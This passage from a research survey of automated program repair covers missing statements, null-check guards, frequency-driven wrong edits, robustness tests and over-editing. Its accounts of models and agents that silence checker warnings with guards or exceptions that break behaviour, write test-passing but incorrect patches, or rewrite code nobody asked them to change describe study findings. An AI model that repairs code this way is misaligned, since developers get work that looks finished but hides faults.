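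Chen and colleagues tried byte-pair encoding in early experiments and found it less effective than copying. Kang and Yoo (2022) used it in *GLAD*, but also trained their language model on the faulty project before each repair, because names such as `isDelProp` never occurred in the model's general training data.

### How often the missing code is the problem

Kang and Yoo also collected the published results of 40 repair tools, learned and hand-designed, on Defects4J. Together, the tools had correctly fixed 138 of the faults. Kang and Yoo then checked which properties of the developer's patch best predicted whether any tool had fixed a fault.

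The amount of added code most clearly predicted whether a fault had been fixed. At least one tool had fixed 91.7% of the faults that needed fewer than 16 added characters, compared with 22.7% of those that needed more than 32. The number of deleted characters had no consistent relation to success. This is consistent with the difference between rearranging and writing code, since a tool can delete a long passage in one step but has to get every added token right.

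Kang and Yoo next read the patches for all 48 unfixed faults that needed 16 to 63 added characters. They distinguish two kinds of omission. In a weak omission, the developer adds code to an existing statement. SequenceR repaired one such fault by changing `update(width, height)` to `update(width, height, true)`. In a strong omission, the developer adds a whole new statement, as in the failed repair with the cast.

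Of the 48 faults, 13 had a weak omission and 28 a strong one. Two had both, so 39 faults (81.3%) had an omission. Strong omissions are a structural problem for models that translate a faulty statement into a correct one, because there is no faulty statement to translate. They are also harder to locate, because test runs cannot mark a missing line as suspicious. Chen and colleagues gave this difficulty in locating them as their reason for leaving added lines out of SequenceR.

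The 81.3% lacks a direct comparison because Kang and Yoo did not count omissions among the faults of similar size that tools had fixed, and omissions could be common there too. As a rough benchmark, Hata and colleagues' figures show that 104 of 330 Defects4J bugs (32%) needed only added lines. That definition is stricter, because a single deleted line disqualifies a bug, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that omissions are overrepresented among the unfixed faults.

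### What pretrained models changed

A language model learns to continue text or fill in gaps, so it can write a statement where there was none before. It has also learned the names in thousands of public libraries. Generating a new statement is therefore no longer especially difficult in itself, but the model still needs information about which names exist in the project.

Prenner and Robbes gave Chart-10 to GPT-3.5, along with the comment above the method and the error message. Its patch escaped the text, as the fix required, by calling `StringEscapeUtils.escapeHtml`, a real method from the Apache Commons library, and included the correct import statement. The 2019 model could not have written that call at all. But JFreeChart doesn't use Apache Commons, so GPT-3.5's patch would not compile. When the researchers made GPT-3.5 use the names from the developer's fix, it produced a correct patch.

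To measure how much missing names matter, Prenner and Robbes trained several versions of the 60-million-parameter CodeT5 on Python bugs from TSSB-3M. Each version received the buggy code and, in most cases, some additional help. The table gives the share of exact matches on bugs whose fix needs at least one name from outside the 30 lines around the bug:

| Additional help | Fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
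| Names that a second network picked from the file | 24.6% |
| A longer stretch of code, up to 5,120 tokens in all | 27.6% |
| The needed names that occur in the file, each mixed with 20 unrelated ones | 28.8% |
| The needed names that occur in the file | 36.3% |
| All the needed names | 65.2% |

Given all the right names, the model fixed more than three times as many of these bugs as it did without help. This is strong evidence that missing names cause many of the failures, but it overstates their effect, because a list of exactly the right names also reveals much of the fix. When the model had to pick out each right name from among 20 others, the gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 10.1.

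Even with a perfect list of the required names, accuracy dropped sharply for fixes that needed many new ones. Prenner and Robbes suspect that arranging the names is then the difficult part.

CodeT5 is tiny by current standards, but larger models have trouble with project-specific names too. *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* (2025) gives the example of Closure-14, where the developer only replaced the constant `UNCOND` with `ON_EX`. By Kang and Yoo's measure this should be an easy fix, since it adds just a few characters. But both constants belong to the type `Branch`, which is defined in another file, and the paper argues that a model limited to the buggy function is unlikely to understand them. Its remedy is to search the project for relevant code and add it to the prompt. *RelRepair* (2025) takes a similar approach.

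Some of the missing knowledge is outside the code. *Hierarchical Knowledge Injection for Improving LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) gave models information about each bug in stages, ending with the project's documentation and past issues. The last stage raised the fix rate to 79%, 5% more than the stage before. GPT-4o-mini still failed to fix 85 bugs with all of this information.

Names no longer seem to be the main obstacle for stronger models. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 832 Defects4J bugs. The models received the faulty functions and, in most settings, tests, but could not look anything up in the project. Between 21.0% and 55.9% of the patches passed the developers' tests, depending on the model and setting.

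The researchers read 812 of the repairs and found what they call a repair hallucination in 72.7%. The term covers any patch that fails to compile, fails a test or departs from what the developer intended. In 45.9% of these cases the model had misidentified the cause of the bug, and in 18.5% it had chosen the wrong way to fix it. All other errors, including invented names and missing imports, make up at most the remaining 36%, even though the models had no way to check which names existed.

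A coding agent can search the project for a name before using it, so it should use fewer wrong names, but searching alone does not reveal the cause of a bug. The results for o4-mini on multi-hunk bugs are consistent with this, since giving it whole files helped its patches compile but hardly raised the number that passed the tests. Cai and colleagues excluded bugs whose fix consists only of an entirely new function, so that kind of omission remains untested here.

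## Missing null checks and other guards

Guard checks are short, common conditions that stop an operation from running on an unsafe value. In Java the unsafe value is most often `null`, which a variable holds when it refers to no object. Calling a method on such a variable raises a NullPointerException, which can crash the program.

Programmers write guards in several ways. Bader, Scott and colleagues (2019), in *Getafix*, show three from Facebook's code, slightly shortened here. The first is an early return:

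```
View v = ViewUtil.findView(name);
if (v == null) {
    return;
}
data.send(v, "UPDATE");
```

The second adds a condition, `mThread != null`, to an existing if statement:

```
if (key != 0 && mThread != null) {
    mThread.cancel(key);
} else {
    ThreadPool.tryCancel(key);
}
```

The third is a conditional expression, which has one value if a condition holds and another if it doesn't:

```
Window w = win != null ? win.get() : null;
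```

All three guards prevent a crash, but they differ in what happens next. The early return ends the method before it sends anything. The added condition makes the program call `ThreadPool` instead. The conditional expression sets `w` to null, so the code that uses `w` needs its own guard, which it has in Facebook's version. To write a guard, a tool therefore has to know that a value can be null, choose a place and a form for the check, and decide what the program should do when the value is null.

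### A check the model left out

The third failed repair that Tufano and colleagues printed lacks a null check. The developer's fix added an if-block at the start of the method body to test whether the variable `out` is null. The model instead changed the type in `TYPE_1.info(this, VAR_1)`, which looks like a logging call. The developer's version shows that this type was already right.

The model had every name it needed for the null check. The words `if` and `null` are part of Java itself, and `out` kept its real name during abstraction, so it was apparently one of the idioms. Tufano and colleagues attribute the failure to the model not recognising that the object could be null, rather than to training frequency.

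The model could write guards. Six of the successful repairs in the same paper add a condition, and all six match the developer's fix exactly. Four are null checks. One returns 0 if an object is null and otherwise calls `getValue` on it, another does the same for the length of a string, and two handle a called method that returns null. Of the other two repairs, one checks a variable's size before using it and the other prevents the program from adding a value twice. Across all the models, correct fixes insert an if statement into a block 147 times.

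### How common null checks are

Campos and Maia (2019), in *Discovering Common Bug-fix Patterns*, analysed 4,590,405 bug-fixing commits from 101,471 Java projects on GitHub and found that 1,340,488 of them (29.2%) added a null check. The next most common of the five patterns they looked for was a change to the right-hand side of an assignment, at 11.1%. The first version of their study, from 2017, gave the same figure for null checks. Its abstract, which Wilson (2021) reproduces in *Common Bug-Fix Patterns*, adds that 76% of those null-check commits contained none of the other four patterns.

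The count is approximate. A commit qualifies if any file it changed has more null checks afterwards than before, so a commit that corrects a number and also adds a new feature with a null check would count. But the definition covers only `if` statements whose condition is a comparison with null, so it would miss conditional expressions and probably longer conditions such as `key != 0 && mThread != null`.

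How common a pattern appears also depends on what a study counts. Campos and Maia took their five patterns from an earlier study of seven projects, which counted individual changes instead of whole commits. In that study, added preconditions were not among the three most common patterns.

A manual check supports the higher figure. Campos and Maia read 369 fixes in Defects4J, whose creators had removed unrelated changes, and found that 119 (32%) added a precondition. That count includes conditions other than null checks, but it confirms that developers often fix bugs by adding guards.

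The 2019 model probably trained on thousands of null checks. The commits that Tufano and colleagues collected yielded about three changed methods each. If 29% of the commits added a null check, each in only one method, about 10% of the pairs would contain one, or about 4,700 of the 47,000 training pairs for small methods. The filters might change this number, but the name filter should not remove many null checks, because they rarely introduce a new name. Rarity in the training data therefore probably does not explain why the model missed this one.

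### Common overall, improbable in each place

An edit can be common across the data and still be improbable at the exact place where it is needed. Suppose a null check is the right fix for 10% of methods, and a particular method has four places where the check could go. If nothing in the code favors one of these places, a well-trained model gives the token `if` a probability of about 2.5% at each. The original token is far more probable each time, so greedy decoding leaves out the check even though the model's 10% estimate is correct.

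More examples of null checks would not solve this problem, because the estimate is already correct. The model needs a clue that makes one place much more likely than the others, and that clue is often in another part of the program.

Karimipour, Joos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors*, give an example with two classes. The class `User` has a field named `mapView` that the program doesn't fill when it creates a user, and a method `getMapView` that returns this field. Another class, `Controller`, contains the line

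```
move(user.getMapView().getCenter());
```

This line fails if `mapView` is still null, but the surrounding method doesn't show that it can be. A model that receives only this method can at best learn that methods with names like `getMapView` sometimes return null. If the reason `out` could be null was also outside the method, the 2019 model could not have found it.

Another possible explanation for the failure is that null checks on variables like `out`, or at the start of methods like this one, were rare in the training data, even though null checks in general were not. Tufano and colleagues do not report success by context, so it is unclear from their results whether the failure came from a rare context or from missing information.

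### Supplying the "if" in advance

When a guard is missing, as with other missing statements, a model that translates buggy code into fixed code has no old code to turn into the guard. It has to stop copying at the right point, write the guard and then resume copying. Kang and Yoo designed GLAD to remove this difficulty. Of the 48 unfixed Defects4J faults they examined, 17 were missing code related to an if condition, and many of these needed complex conditions.

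GLAD writes the `if` itself and leaves only the condition to a language model. For each suspicious place in the program, it goes through these steps:

1. It takes the code of the method up to that place and appends `if (`.
2. A debugger, a tool that can pause a running program and inspect it, lists the variables available there, with their types and methods.
3. The language model continues the text with a condition of at most 15 tokens, keeping up to 10,000 candidates in its beam search. A grammar based on types allows only tokens that fit. After `n.`, for example, the model can choose only among the fields and methods that `n` actually has.
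4. The debugger evaluates each condition while the tests run, and GLAD uses the results to discard some conditions and rank the others.
5. GLAD completes the patch in one of three ways. It adds a body that returns a simple value or throws an exception, wraps the following code in the condition, or attaches the condition to an existing one.
6. It runs the full tests on the patches in order of rank.

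The ranking in step 4 depends on a simple observation. If a patch adds a new if statement with its own body, the condition must be true at least once in every failing test. Otherwise the new body never runs in that test, and the test still fails. Formally, let F be the set of failing tests, and let p(e, i) be the value of condition p when test e reaches the place for the i-th time. A correct condition then satisfies

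$$\forall e \in F,\ \exists i:\ p(e,i) = \text{true}$$

GLAD discards conditions that are never true in the failing test. It ranks the rest by the number of passing tests in which they are ever true, fewest first, because a good patch should change working behaviour as little as possible. It breaks ties using the language model's probabilities. When a patch wraps existing code in a condition, GLAD reverses the rule, because the wrapped code is skipped when the condition is false.

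The developer's fix for the bug Closure-15 shows how this works:

```
if (n.isDelProp()) {
    return true;
}
```

The original code then calls a method on `n`, so `n` is presumably never null in the passing tests that reach this point. The condition `n != null` would be true in all of them and would rank near the bottom, even if the language model scored it as very natural. The condition `n.isDelProp()` is true only for a particular kind of node, so it affects fewer tests.

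Kang and Yoo tested GLAD on 95 bugs from the older version of Defects4J, all involving if statements. Given the exact location of each bug, GLAD correctly fixed 28, including 16 that no earlier learned tool had fixed. Given only the faulty method, it fixed 19. Across both settings, it fixed eight bugs that none of the 40 surveyed tools had fixed. It also fixed 20 of 89 bugs from projects added in a later version of Defects4J, so its success was not limited to the most heavily studied bugs.

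Plain null checks contributed little to this advance. Older tools could already add them from hand-written templates, and most of GLAD's new fixes needed more complex conditions. A template tool can try a check in many places and keep a version that passes the tests, so it doesn't need to work out which value is null. The 2019 model had no tests, so it had to identify values that might be null from the code alone.

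### Learning guards from warnings at Facebook

Getafix, a system by Bader and colleagues, starts with a report from a static analyser, a program that looks for likely faults without running the code. The report identifies a variable that may be null on a particular line. Getafix then only has to find a suitable fix, so researchers can see how hard that step is by itself.

It learns from earlier fixes for the same kind of warning. It splits each fix into small edits to the syntax tree and repeatedly merges the two most similar edits into a pattern, putting a numbered hole wherever they differ. Suppose one developer guarded `task.makeProgress();` with an early return, and another did the same for `mListView.clearListeners();`. Merging the two edits gives this pattern, in which h0 stands for the object and h1 for the method:

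```
h0.h1();   →   if (h0 == null) return;
               h0.h1();
```

Further merges produce more general patterns, such as one that inserts a null check before any statement. Getafix keeps patterns at every level of generality because the specific ones contain information about where they apply.

Several patterns often apply to the same warning, so Getafix multiplies three scores to rank them:

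- **Prevalence** is the share of past fixes that used the pattern.
- **Location** is the share of those fixes that applied the pattern at the same distance from the warning.
- **Specialisation** is higher for patterns that match fewer places in the code. A pattern that matches one tree node in 200 scores 200.

Bader and colleagues work through an example with assumed values for three patterns:

| Pattern | Prevalence | Location | Specialisation | Product |
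|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early return before a call on the variable | 0.02 | 0.90 | 200 | 3.6 |
| Null test joined to the call by `&&` | 0.05 | 0.95 | 40 | 1.9 |
| Early return at any place | 0.03 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.3 |

The least common pattern ranks first because it fits the surrounding code best. The ranking thus distinguishes how common an edit is in general from how well it suits a particular place.

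Bader and colleagues tested Getafix on 1,268 past fixes for six kinds of warning. They counted a suggestion as correct only if it matched the developer's fix exactly, apart from empty lines.

| Warning | Examples | First suggestion right | One of first five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible use of null | 804 | 12% | 19% |
| Number wrapped in a new object | 260 | 91% | 92% |
| Objects compared by identity | 79 | 28% | 67% |
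| Default character set | 55 | 51% | 76% |
| Unclear operator order | 49 | 12% | 61% |
| Discouraged way to create an object | 21 | 29% | 52% |

Null warnings had by far the most examples but the lowest accuracy when the first five suggestions were counted. Bader and colleagues explain that developers respond to these warnings in many ways. Some add one of the guards above, while others are sure that the value can never be null and add an assertion to tell the analyser so. Some fixes throw an exception with a custom message, and Getafix cannot predict the wording. Accuracy on null warnings rose when the researchers supplied more of the 804 examples, but the extra examples didn't make up for the variety of possible fixes.

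Exact match also greatly understates how useful the suggestions were. At Facebook, Getafix showed developers only its first suggestion, and only if the analyser no longer gave its warning on the patched code. Over three months, developers dealt with about 250 null warnings that came with a suggestion and accepted 106 of the suggestions (42%) directly. In another 9% of cases they wrote an equivalent fix, and in 10% they used a pattern that Getafix knew but had not ranked first. In the rest, they wrote a custom fix, added an assertion or removed the code.

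This 42% is not directly comparable with the 12% in the table, because the analyser had already filtered the suggestions. But the gap fits Bader and colleagues' explanation that developers often accept a fix they would not have written themselves.

Getafix does not handle bugs whose fix depends on distant code, such as a definition in a parent class. Bader and colleagues also warn that an early return may prevent a crash but change the program in an unacceptable way. They rely on a human reviewer to notice such changes.

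### A language model with a flowchart

Karimipour and colleagues used a modern language model, GPT-5.1, without its reasoning mode to address null warnings. Their system, NullRepair, helps programmers add NullAway, a strict null checker, to existing Java projects. NullAway assumes that no value can be null unless it is marked in the code with the annotation `@Nullable`. An automatic tool can add many of these annotations, but about a quarter of the initial errors remain and require changes to the program itself.

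The researchers first resolved 200 such errors by hand and recorded each decision in a flowchart. NullRepair follows the flowchart for every error:

1. It tries a few safe rewrites. For example, it replaces `x.equals(y)`, which fails if `x` is null, with `Objects.equals(x, y)`, which doesn't.
2. It asks the language model whether the warning is a false alarm. The model may request other parts of the project before it answers. If the value can never be null, NullRepair adds a marker that silences the warning and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.
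3. If the warning is real and a further `@Nullable` label would resolve it, NullRepair adds the label and deals with any new errors that result.
4. Otherwise, it searches the project for places that use the same value safely and gives them to the model as examples for a patch.

In the `mapView` example, a third class, `Dashboard`, already checks the value and returns the point (−1, −1) if there is no map. NullRepair shows this code to the model, which then uses the same point in `Controller`. Without the example, the model skipped the operation when the map was missing. Both patches prevent the crash, but only the one that uses (−1, −1) follows the project's convention. The search thus gives the model information about what null means in this program that the faulty method does not contain.

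The test covered 1,119 errors in 12 projects. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 each error with the surrounding code in a single prompt. They also tried mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that could explore the project, edit any file and run both the build and NullAway. The researchers then applied the patches that had resolved the errors they targeted and ran each project's tests.

| | NullRepair | Single prompt | mini-SWE-agent |
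|---|---|---|---|
| Errors resolved | 63% | 72% | 78% |
| Projects with failing tests | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Failing tests, out of 15,003 | 35 | 2,822 | 1,233 |

NullRepair did worst by the checker's standard but far better than the other methods on the projects' own tests, and the difference is much too large to come only from its smaller number of patches. The test counts don't measure how many patches were bad, because a single patch can break hundreds of tests. In the jadx project, more than 80% of the tests failed after either of the other methods was applied. The exception was Mockito, where NullRepair caused 34 failures and the agent caused none.

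NullRepair cost about five cents and took 1.2 minutes per error, roughly the same as the agent. The researchers developed the flowchart on three of the 12 projects, but excluding those three hardly changed the results.

### Guards that hide the cause

The opposite of omitting a guard is adding one that prevents a crash without correcting the mistake behind it. One of the successful null checks of Tufano and colleagues already has this flaw. The original method sets a string to null and then asks for its length, which always fails. In simplified form, with an invented name, the repaired code is:

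```
String text = null;
return text == null ? 0 : text.length();
```

The patch removes the crash, but the method now always returns 0, which a plain `return 0;` would also do. If the programmer wanted the length of a real string, the method still has a bug. Tufano and colleagues suggest that the developer may have wanted to make sure the string was empty. They also note that the model may have learned a poor habit from developers, since its patch is identical to the human one. For the same reason, the exact-match metric counts the patch as a full success.

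The patches in Karimipour and colleagues' study show the same problem in a newer model, with more serious results. In one project, a method called `getChannel` returns null if it cannot find a channel, and another method creates a new channel only when it receives that null. Both the single prompt and the agent replaced the null with an exception. The checker accepted the change, but the program could no longer create a new channel because `getChannel` threw the exception first.

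In another project, a method named `clear` resets a field by setting it to null. The single-prompt patch deleted that line, which removed the warning but also the reset. Both repair methods sometimes filled an empty field with an invented default value. One patch gave new tasks the status "scheduled", although null could mean that a task had no status yet.

The agent could run NullAway after every change, but the result only showed whether the warning was gone, and a guard or an exception is often the shortest way to remove it. Incorrect patches can also pass tests. Kang and Yoo report that GLAD found patches that passed every test for 34 of the newer Defects4J bugs, but the patches were correct for only 20 of them.

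Many guards are unnecessary because the value can never be null. Karimipour and colleagues reviewed patches for 75 errors that all three methods had resolved. According to the reviewers' comments, 42 of these errors were false alarms, which were best handled by leaving the program's behaviour unchanged. NullRepair correctly classified 33 of the 42 as false alarms. It also misclassified six of the remaining 33 errors, which were real, as false alarms, so avoiding unnecessary guards risks omitting necessary ones.

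The reviewers judged 39% of NullRepair's patches likely to be acceptable, compared with 24% of the agent's and 21% of those from a single prompt. They preferred NullRepair's patch to both others in 28 cases, in 21 of them because NullRepair had recognised a false alarm. The reviewers had co-written the study but did not know which method had produced each patch. Their first ratings also agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, so the percentages are less certain than the test results.

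In 21 cases, the reviewers preferred at least one of the simpler methods' patches to NullRepair's. In seven of those cases, NullRepair had added a superfluous check or an unrelated change. Throwing an exception can also be a reasonable guard when it is unclear how the program should handle a missing value, because it stops the program near the fault, whereas an early return lets it continue.

These results apply to an agent whose task was to remove a checker's warnings. An agent that starts from a bug report and a failing test has more information about the intended behaviour, so it may add unnecessary guards less often.

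## When a frequent edit is applied in the wrong place

An unnecessary null check is one example of a broader failure, in which a model makes a change that is common in its training data but unwarranted in the code at hand. Three other outcomes can look similar. The model may return the buggy code unchanged. It may produce a partial fix, such as the first failed repair of Tufano and colleagues, which makes only correct edits but omits others that are needed. Or it may produce a valid alternative, such as `-dim / 2d` in place of `-0.5 * dim`, which differs from the developer's text but works just as well.

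Reading a patch usually shows whether an edit is wrong, and counting shows whether it is common. But a single patch isn't enough to establish that the model made the edit because it is common.

### An operator replaced by a method call

The fourth failed repair that Tufano and colleagues printed concerns a method that returns true or false. In its simplest form, with invented names, the faulty line would be:

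```
return first && second;
```

The operator `&&` means "and", so the result is true only if both variables are true. The developer negated the second variable, which gives `first && !second`. The model kept both variables and replaced the operator with a method call, which gives `first.equals(second)`. The two versions compare as follows:

| `first` | `second` | Developer's version | Model's version |
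|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true |
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | false |
| false | false | false | true |

Tufano and colleagues call the model's fix the opposite of the developer's, which is true for three of the four combinations in this simplified form. The patch might not compile, because Java's basic `boolean` values have no methods.

Tufano and colleagues attribute the error to how often developers in the training data replace `==` with `.equals()`. This is usually a good repair. For Java objects, `==` tests whether two objects are the same object, while `.equals()` normally compares their contents, and programmers often write `==` when they mean `.equals()`. The researchers suggest that the model may have treated `&&` like `==` because both consist of one symbol written twice.

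The network is unlikely to treat `&&` and `==` as similar because of their spelling, since it receives each operator as a single token rather than as individual characters. But both operators stand between two expressions and produce a true-or-false value, so training may have given them similar vectors.

The model was capable of the right edit. One of its successful repairs adds a `!` to a condition, and another changes `||` ("or") to `&&`.

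The fifth failed repair could be a similar case. The model removed a type name from a method call, a kind of deletion that occurs 850 times in the models' correct fixes and is the fifth most common. Tufano and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and correct fixes are only a rough guide to the training data. But the count of 850 gives it some support, whereas they give no count for `.equals()`.

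### A wrong keyword and a rare library call

SeqTrans, the system of Chi and colleagues, made a comparable mistake on a security flaw in a program with several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. The faulty line was:

```
private boolean closed = false;
```

The developer inserted the keyword `volatile`, which ensures that when one thread changes the variable, the others read the new value. SeqTrans instead inserted `static`, which makes all objects of the class share one variable. If each object represented a separate connection, closing one would mark all of them as closed. SeqTrans correctly added a check of `closed` to a condition in another line of the same fix.

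Chi and colleagues think the model had learned to add `static` from other fixes, but they give no counts for either keyword. Their explanation also seems to confuse two experiments, because it attributes the error to the model from one but says the model from the other learned to add `static`.

The example with the clearest numbers comes from MulaRec, one of the systems that Zhou and colleagues tested. It predicts the next library calls from a description and the first lines of a Java method, rather than repairing code. In one case, the right answer was `Reader.read`, `System.arraycopy` and `String.copyValueOf`. MulaRec predicted the first two correctly but replaced the last with the `String` constructor. The dataset has 5,046 samples of the constructor and 47 of `String.copyValueOf`, a ratio of about 107 to 1.

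The constructor may be a valid alternative that exact match rejects, since both calls can turn an array of characters into a string with the same contents. Zhou and colleagues attribute the choice to rarity, but frequency did not decide every choice, since MulaRec got `Reader.read` right with only 426 samples.

### Weighing frequency against context

Bayes' rule shows how a common edit can win even where the code points to a rare one. Let f be the frequent edit, r the rare one and x the code that the model receives. Then

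$$\frac{P(f \mid x)}{P(r \mid x)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(r)} \times \frac{P(x \mid f)}{P(x \mid r)}$$

The left side gives the odds of the frequent edit against the rare one for this code. On the right, the first fraction is how much more common the frequent edit is overall, and the second is how much more often code like this occurs with the frequent edit than with the rare one.

Suppose one edit is 100 times as common as another, but the code being repaired is 20 times as typical of the rare edit. The frequent edit is still 100/20 = 5 times as likely. If these are the only possible edits, its probability is 83%, and greedy decoding always chooses it. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the frequent edit is 107 times as common, so a model would choose `String.copyValueOf` only if the context favored it by more than 107 to 1.

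The formula gives the share of similar examples in which each edit occurs. Training pushes a neural network's probabilities towards that share, although the network does not explicitly calculate it.

Choosing the frequent edit is often a good inference. Of six methods like the one in the example, five need the frequent edit, so a model that always chooses it repairs five and fails on one. If training gave the rare edit enough extra weight to reverse that choice, the model would repair that one method but fail on the other five.

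Choosing the frequent edit is a shortcut when the code contains better evidence that the model does not use. Suppose the frequent edit is 100 times as common as the rare one. A detail in the method favors the rare edit by 1,000 to 1, but the model has learned only a cruder pattern that favors it by 20 to 1. The correct odds are then 10 to 1 for the rare edit, while the model's odds are 5 to 1 for the frequent one.

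The `&&` example would be an extreme shortcut. A fix that replaces `==` needs a `==` in the old code, but the simplified line has none. The second fraction should therefore be zero, which no difference in frequency could offset. If Tufano and colleagues are right about the cause, the mistake was treating `&&` as `==`, and frequency only determined which wrong edit followed.

The `static` example differs from the `&&` example because both keywords fit the faulty line. Guessing the more common keyword was reasonable unless the rest of the input showed that several threads use the variable. More context would help in the `static` case, whereas the `&&` line already contained the evidence against the model's edit.

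Edit frequencies from the training data can also be wrong for a new project. If the project needs the two edits equally often, the odds in these cases are 20 to 1 in favor of the edit that was rare in training. A model that still assumes a ratio of 100 to 1 will get most of them wrong.

### How to test these explanations

Researchers came up with all three explanations after looking at the wrong output. This makes the explanations hard to trust, because the training data contains so many common edits that it is easy to find one that resembles almost any wrong patch.

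The most direct test is to remove the suspected examples and retrain the model. For the fourth failed repair, researchers would delete every pair that replaces `==` with `.equals()`, then give the retrained model the same method. If it no longer wrote `.equals()`, that would strongly support the explanation. The test would also need a control model trained with an equal number of randomly chosen pairs removed, and several runs of each version, because random differences in training can change an individual output. This would have been practical for the small 2019 model, which took six hours per run.

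A test that needs less compute changes only one detail of the input. If doubled symbols trigger the mistake, the model should also make it with `||` but not with a single `&`, which gives the same result as `&&` for two plain true-or-false variables. A third method estimates how much each training example raised the probability of the wrong output, by approximating the effect of removing that example without training a new model each time. Training pairs that replace `==` should rank near the top by this estimate.

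Chi and colleagues compared models trained on different data. With one guess per statement, their model fixed 4.7% of vulnerable statements after training only on general bug fixes, 11.3% after training only on vulnerability fixes, and 14.1% after both. The choice of training data therefore matters a great deal, but the comparison is too broad to identify the examples that led to `static`.

### Rewriting code without changing its meaning

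Several teams have run a version of the second test on repair models. They rewrote the faulty program so that it looked different but behaved the same, then checked whether the model could still repair it. A model that relied only on what the code does would be unaffected.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) made 1,098 rewrites of 220 Defects4J bugs. Some renamed a variable, some turned `a == b` into `b == a`, and some replaced a `for` loop with a `while` loop. They ran the tests to check that each rewrite behaved like the original.

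They also asked ten professional developers whether the results looked like code that a person might write. This matters because a model's confusion over a variable called `b5saeqw1` has little practical importance. At least four of the five developers who judged each rewrite agreed that it was natural in 641 cases, which covered 204 bugs. For seven repair systems, the team then checked whether the patch moved between three grades: wrong, plausible but incorrect, and correct. The table shows the four systems that earlier sections describe:

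| System | Bugs with a better patch after a rewrite | Bugs with a worse patch after a rewrite | Relative change in correct fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SequenceR | 2.5% | 6.4% | −29.7% |
| Recoder | 5.9% | 8.3% | −6.5% |
| RewardRepair | 7.8% | 15.7% | −28.6% |
| RepairLLaMA | 13.2% | 17.2% | −23.1% |

Across the seven systems, the outcome changed for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs. SequenceR had the fewest changes but the largest fall in correct fixes, probably because it fixed few bugs to begin with. RepairLLaMA had the most changes, so it was sensitive to wording despite its extensive pretraining.

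A bug counts as changed if any one of its rewrites altered the outcome, so the percentages are higher than the chance that a single rewrite matters. Even so, these systems clearly respond to features of the code that are irrelevant to the bug, and the kind of shortcut described above depends on such features. When a rewrite led to a better patch, the system was able to produce that patch but did not do so for the original wording.

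However, the grades do not show what kind of edit replaced the right one. A rewrite could have led the model to make a common edit, a rare one or none. To test the explanation for `.equals()`, researchers would have to sort the new wrong patches by type of edit and check whether frequent types had become more common.

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that ran this kind of test on four systems, including the 2019 model by Tufano and colleagues. Even the most robust of the four failed on 20% of the rewritten cases.

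De Koning and colleagues rewrote bugs and tested seven language models on them. Success on Defects4J fell for every model, with drops ranging from 4.1% for GPT-4o to 16.0% for Llama 3.1. They also measured how familiar the original code was to each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is also the training loss. Success tended to fall more where the original code was more familiar. The effect was smaller on GitBug-Java, a collection of newer bugs.

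This suggests a rival explanation for part of the sensitivity. A model may have memorised the fix for one bug and fail to reproduce it when the code looks different. The model would still depend on surface form, but because of a single training example rather than a pattern learned from thousands.

### Training a model on chosen kinds of bugs

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) came close to a controlled test of learned edit patterns. They planted 14 kinds of bug, such as changing `<` to `<=` or shifting a list index by one, in working programs, so they knew exactly which edits their training data contained. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,141 faulty programs with their smallest possible fixes.

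The fine-tuned model repaired 93.2% of new programs with the kinds of bug it was trained on, but only 45.8% of programs with 20 other kinds, such as swapping `min` and `max`. A model trained on the same kinds of bug by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the tests and making small changes, repaired 80.2% of programs with familiar kinds and 78.2% of those with unfamiliar ones. The narrow range of edits in the training data was therefore not enough to cause the large drop on unfamiliar bugs, which happened when the model learned by imitating the fixes.

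The fine-tuned model also got worse at program repair and at general programming. In a repeat with one planted bug per program and test problems from another source, it repaired 39.0% of the programs, while the same model without fine-tuning repaired 74.5%. The model's score on a general programming benchmark fell from 32.6% to 17.7% after fine-tuning.

This loss may have occurred because the model applied the edits it had practised to bugs that needed different changes, which is the failure this section describes. Fine-tuning may also have damaged its programming ability more generally. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, but counting how many wrong patches contained one of the 14 practised edits could.

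### When models change more than they need to

Zhu and colleagues mainly study over-editing, in which a model repairs the bug but also rewrites code that was fine. To measure it, they needed bugs with a known smallest fix, so they took 400 Python problems with reference solutions and tests, planted one or two bugs in each solution, and kept only programs that then failed a test. The functions average about 10 lines. The smallest fix changes one token in half the tasks and at most two in 92%.

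They measure edit size as the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. If C is the faulty code, G the known fix and M the model's output, the excess is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

where d is this normalised distance. Suppose a function has 100 tokens, the known fix replaces one and the model replaces 31 without changing the length. The excess is 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.30. The average covers only repairs that pass the tests, so a model gains nothing by leaving a bug alone.

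The table shows nine of the models in their reasoning modes. The last two columns give results for requests that also included an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible.

| Model | Repairs passing | Excess | Passing, with instruction | Excess, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 0.06 | 92% | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 0.07 | 93% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86% | 0.10 | 88% | 0.05 |
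| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.14 | 88% | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85% | 0.15 | 89% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 0.27 | 77% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 0.30 | 83% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 0.39 | 81% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 0.44 | 79% | 0.23 |

Even models with similar success rates differ widely in how much unnecessary editing they do. GPT-5.5 passed nearly as many tests as Kimi K2.6 but did twice as much unnecessary editing. In one task where a single line was wrong, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines, including input checks and handling of missing values, none of which the tests required.

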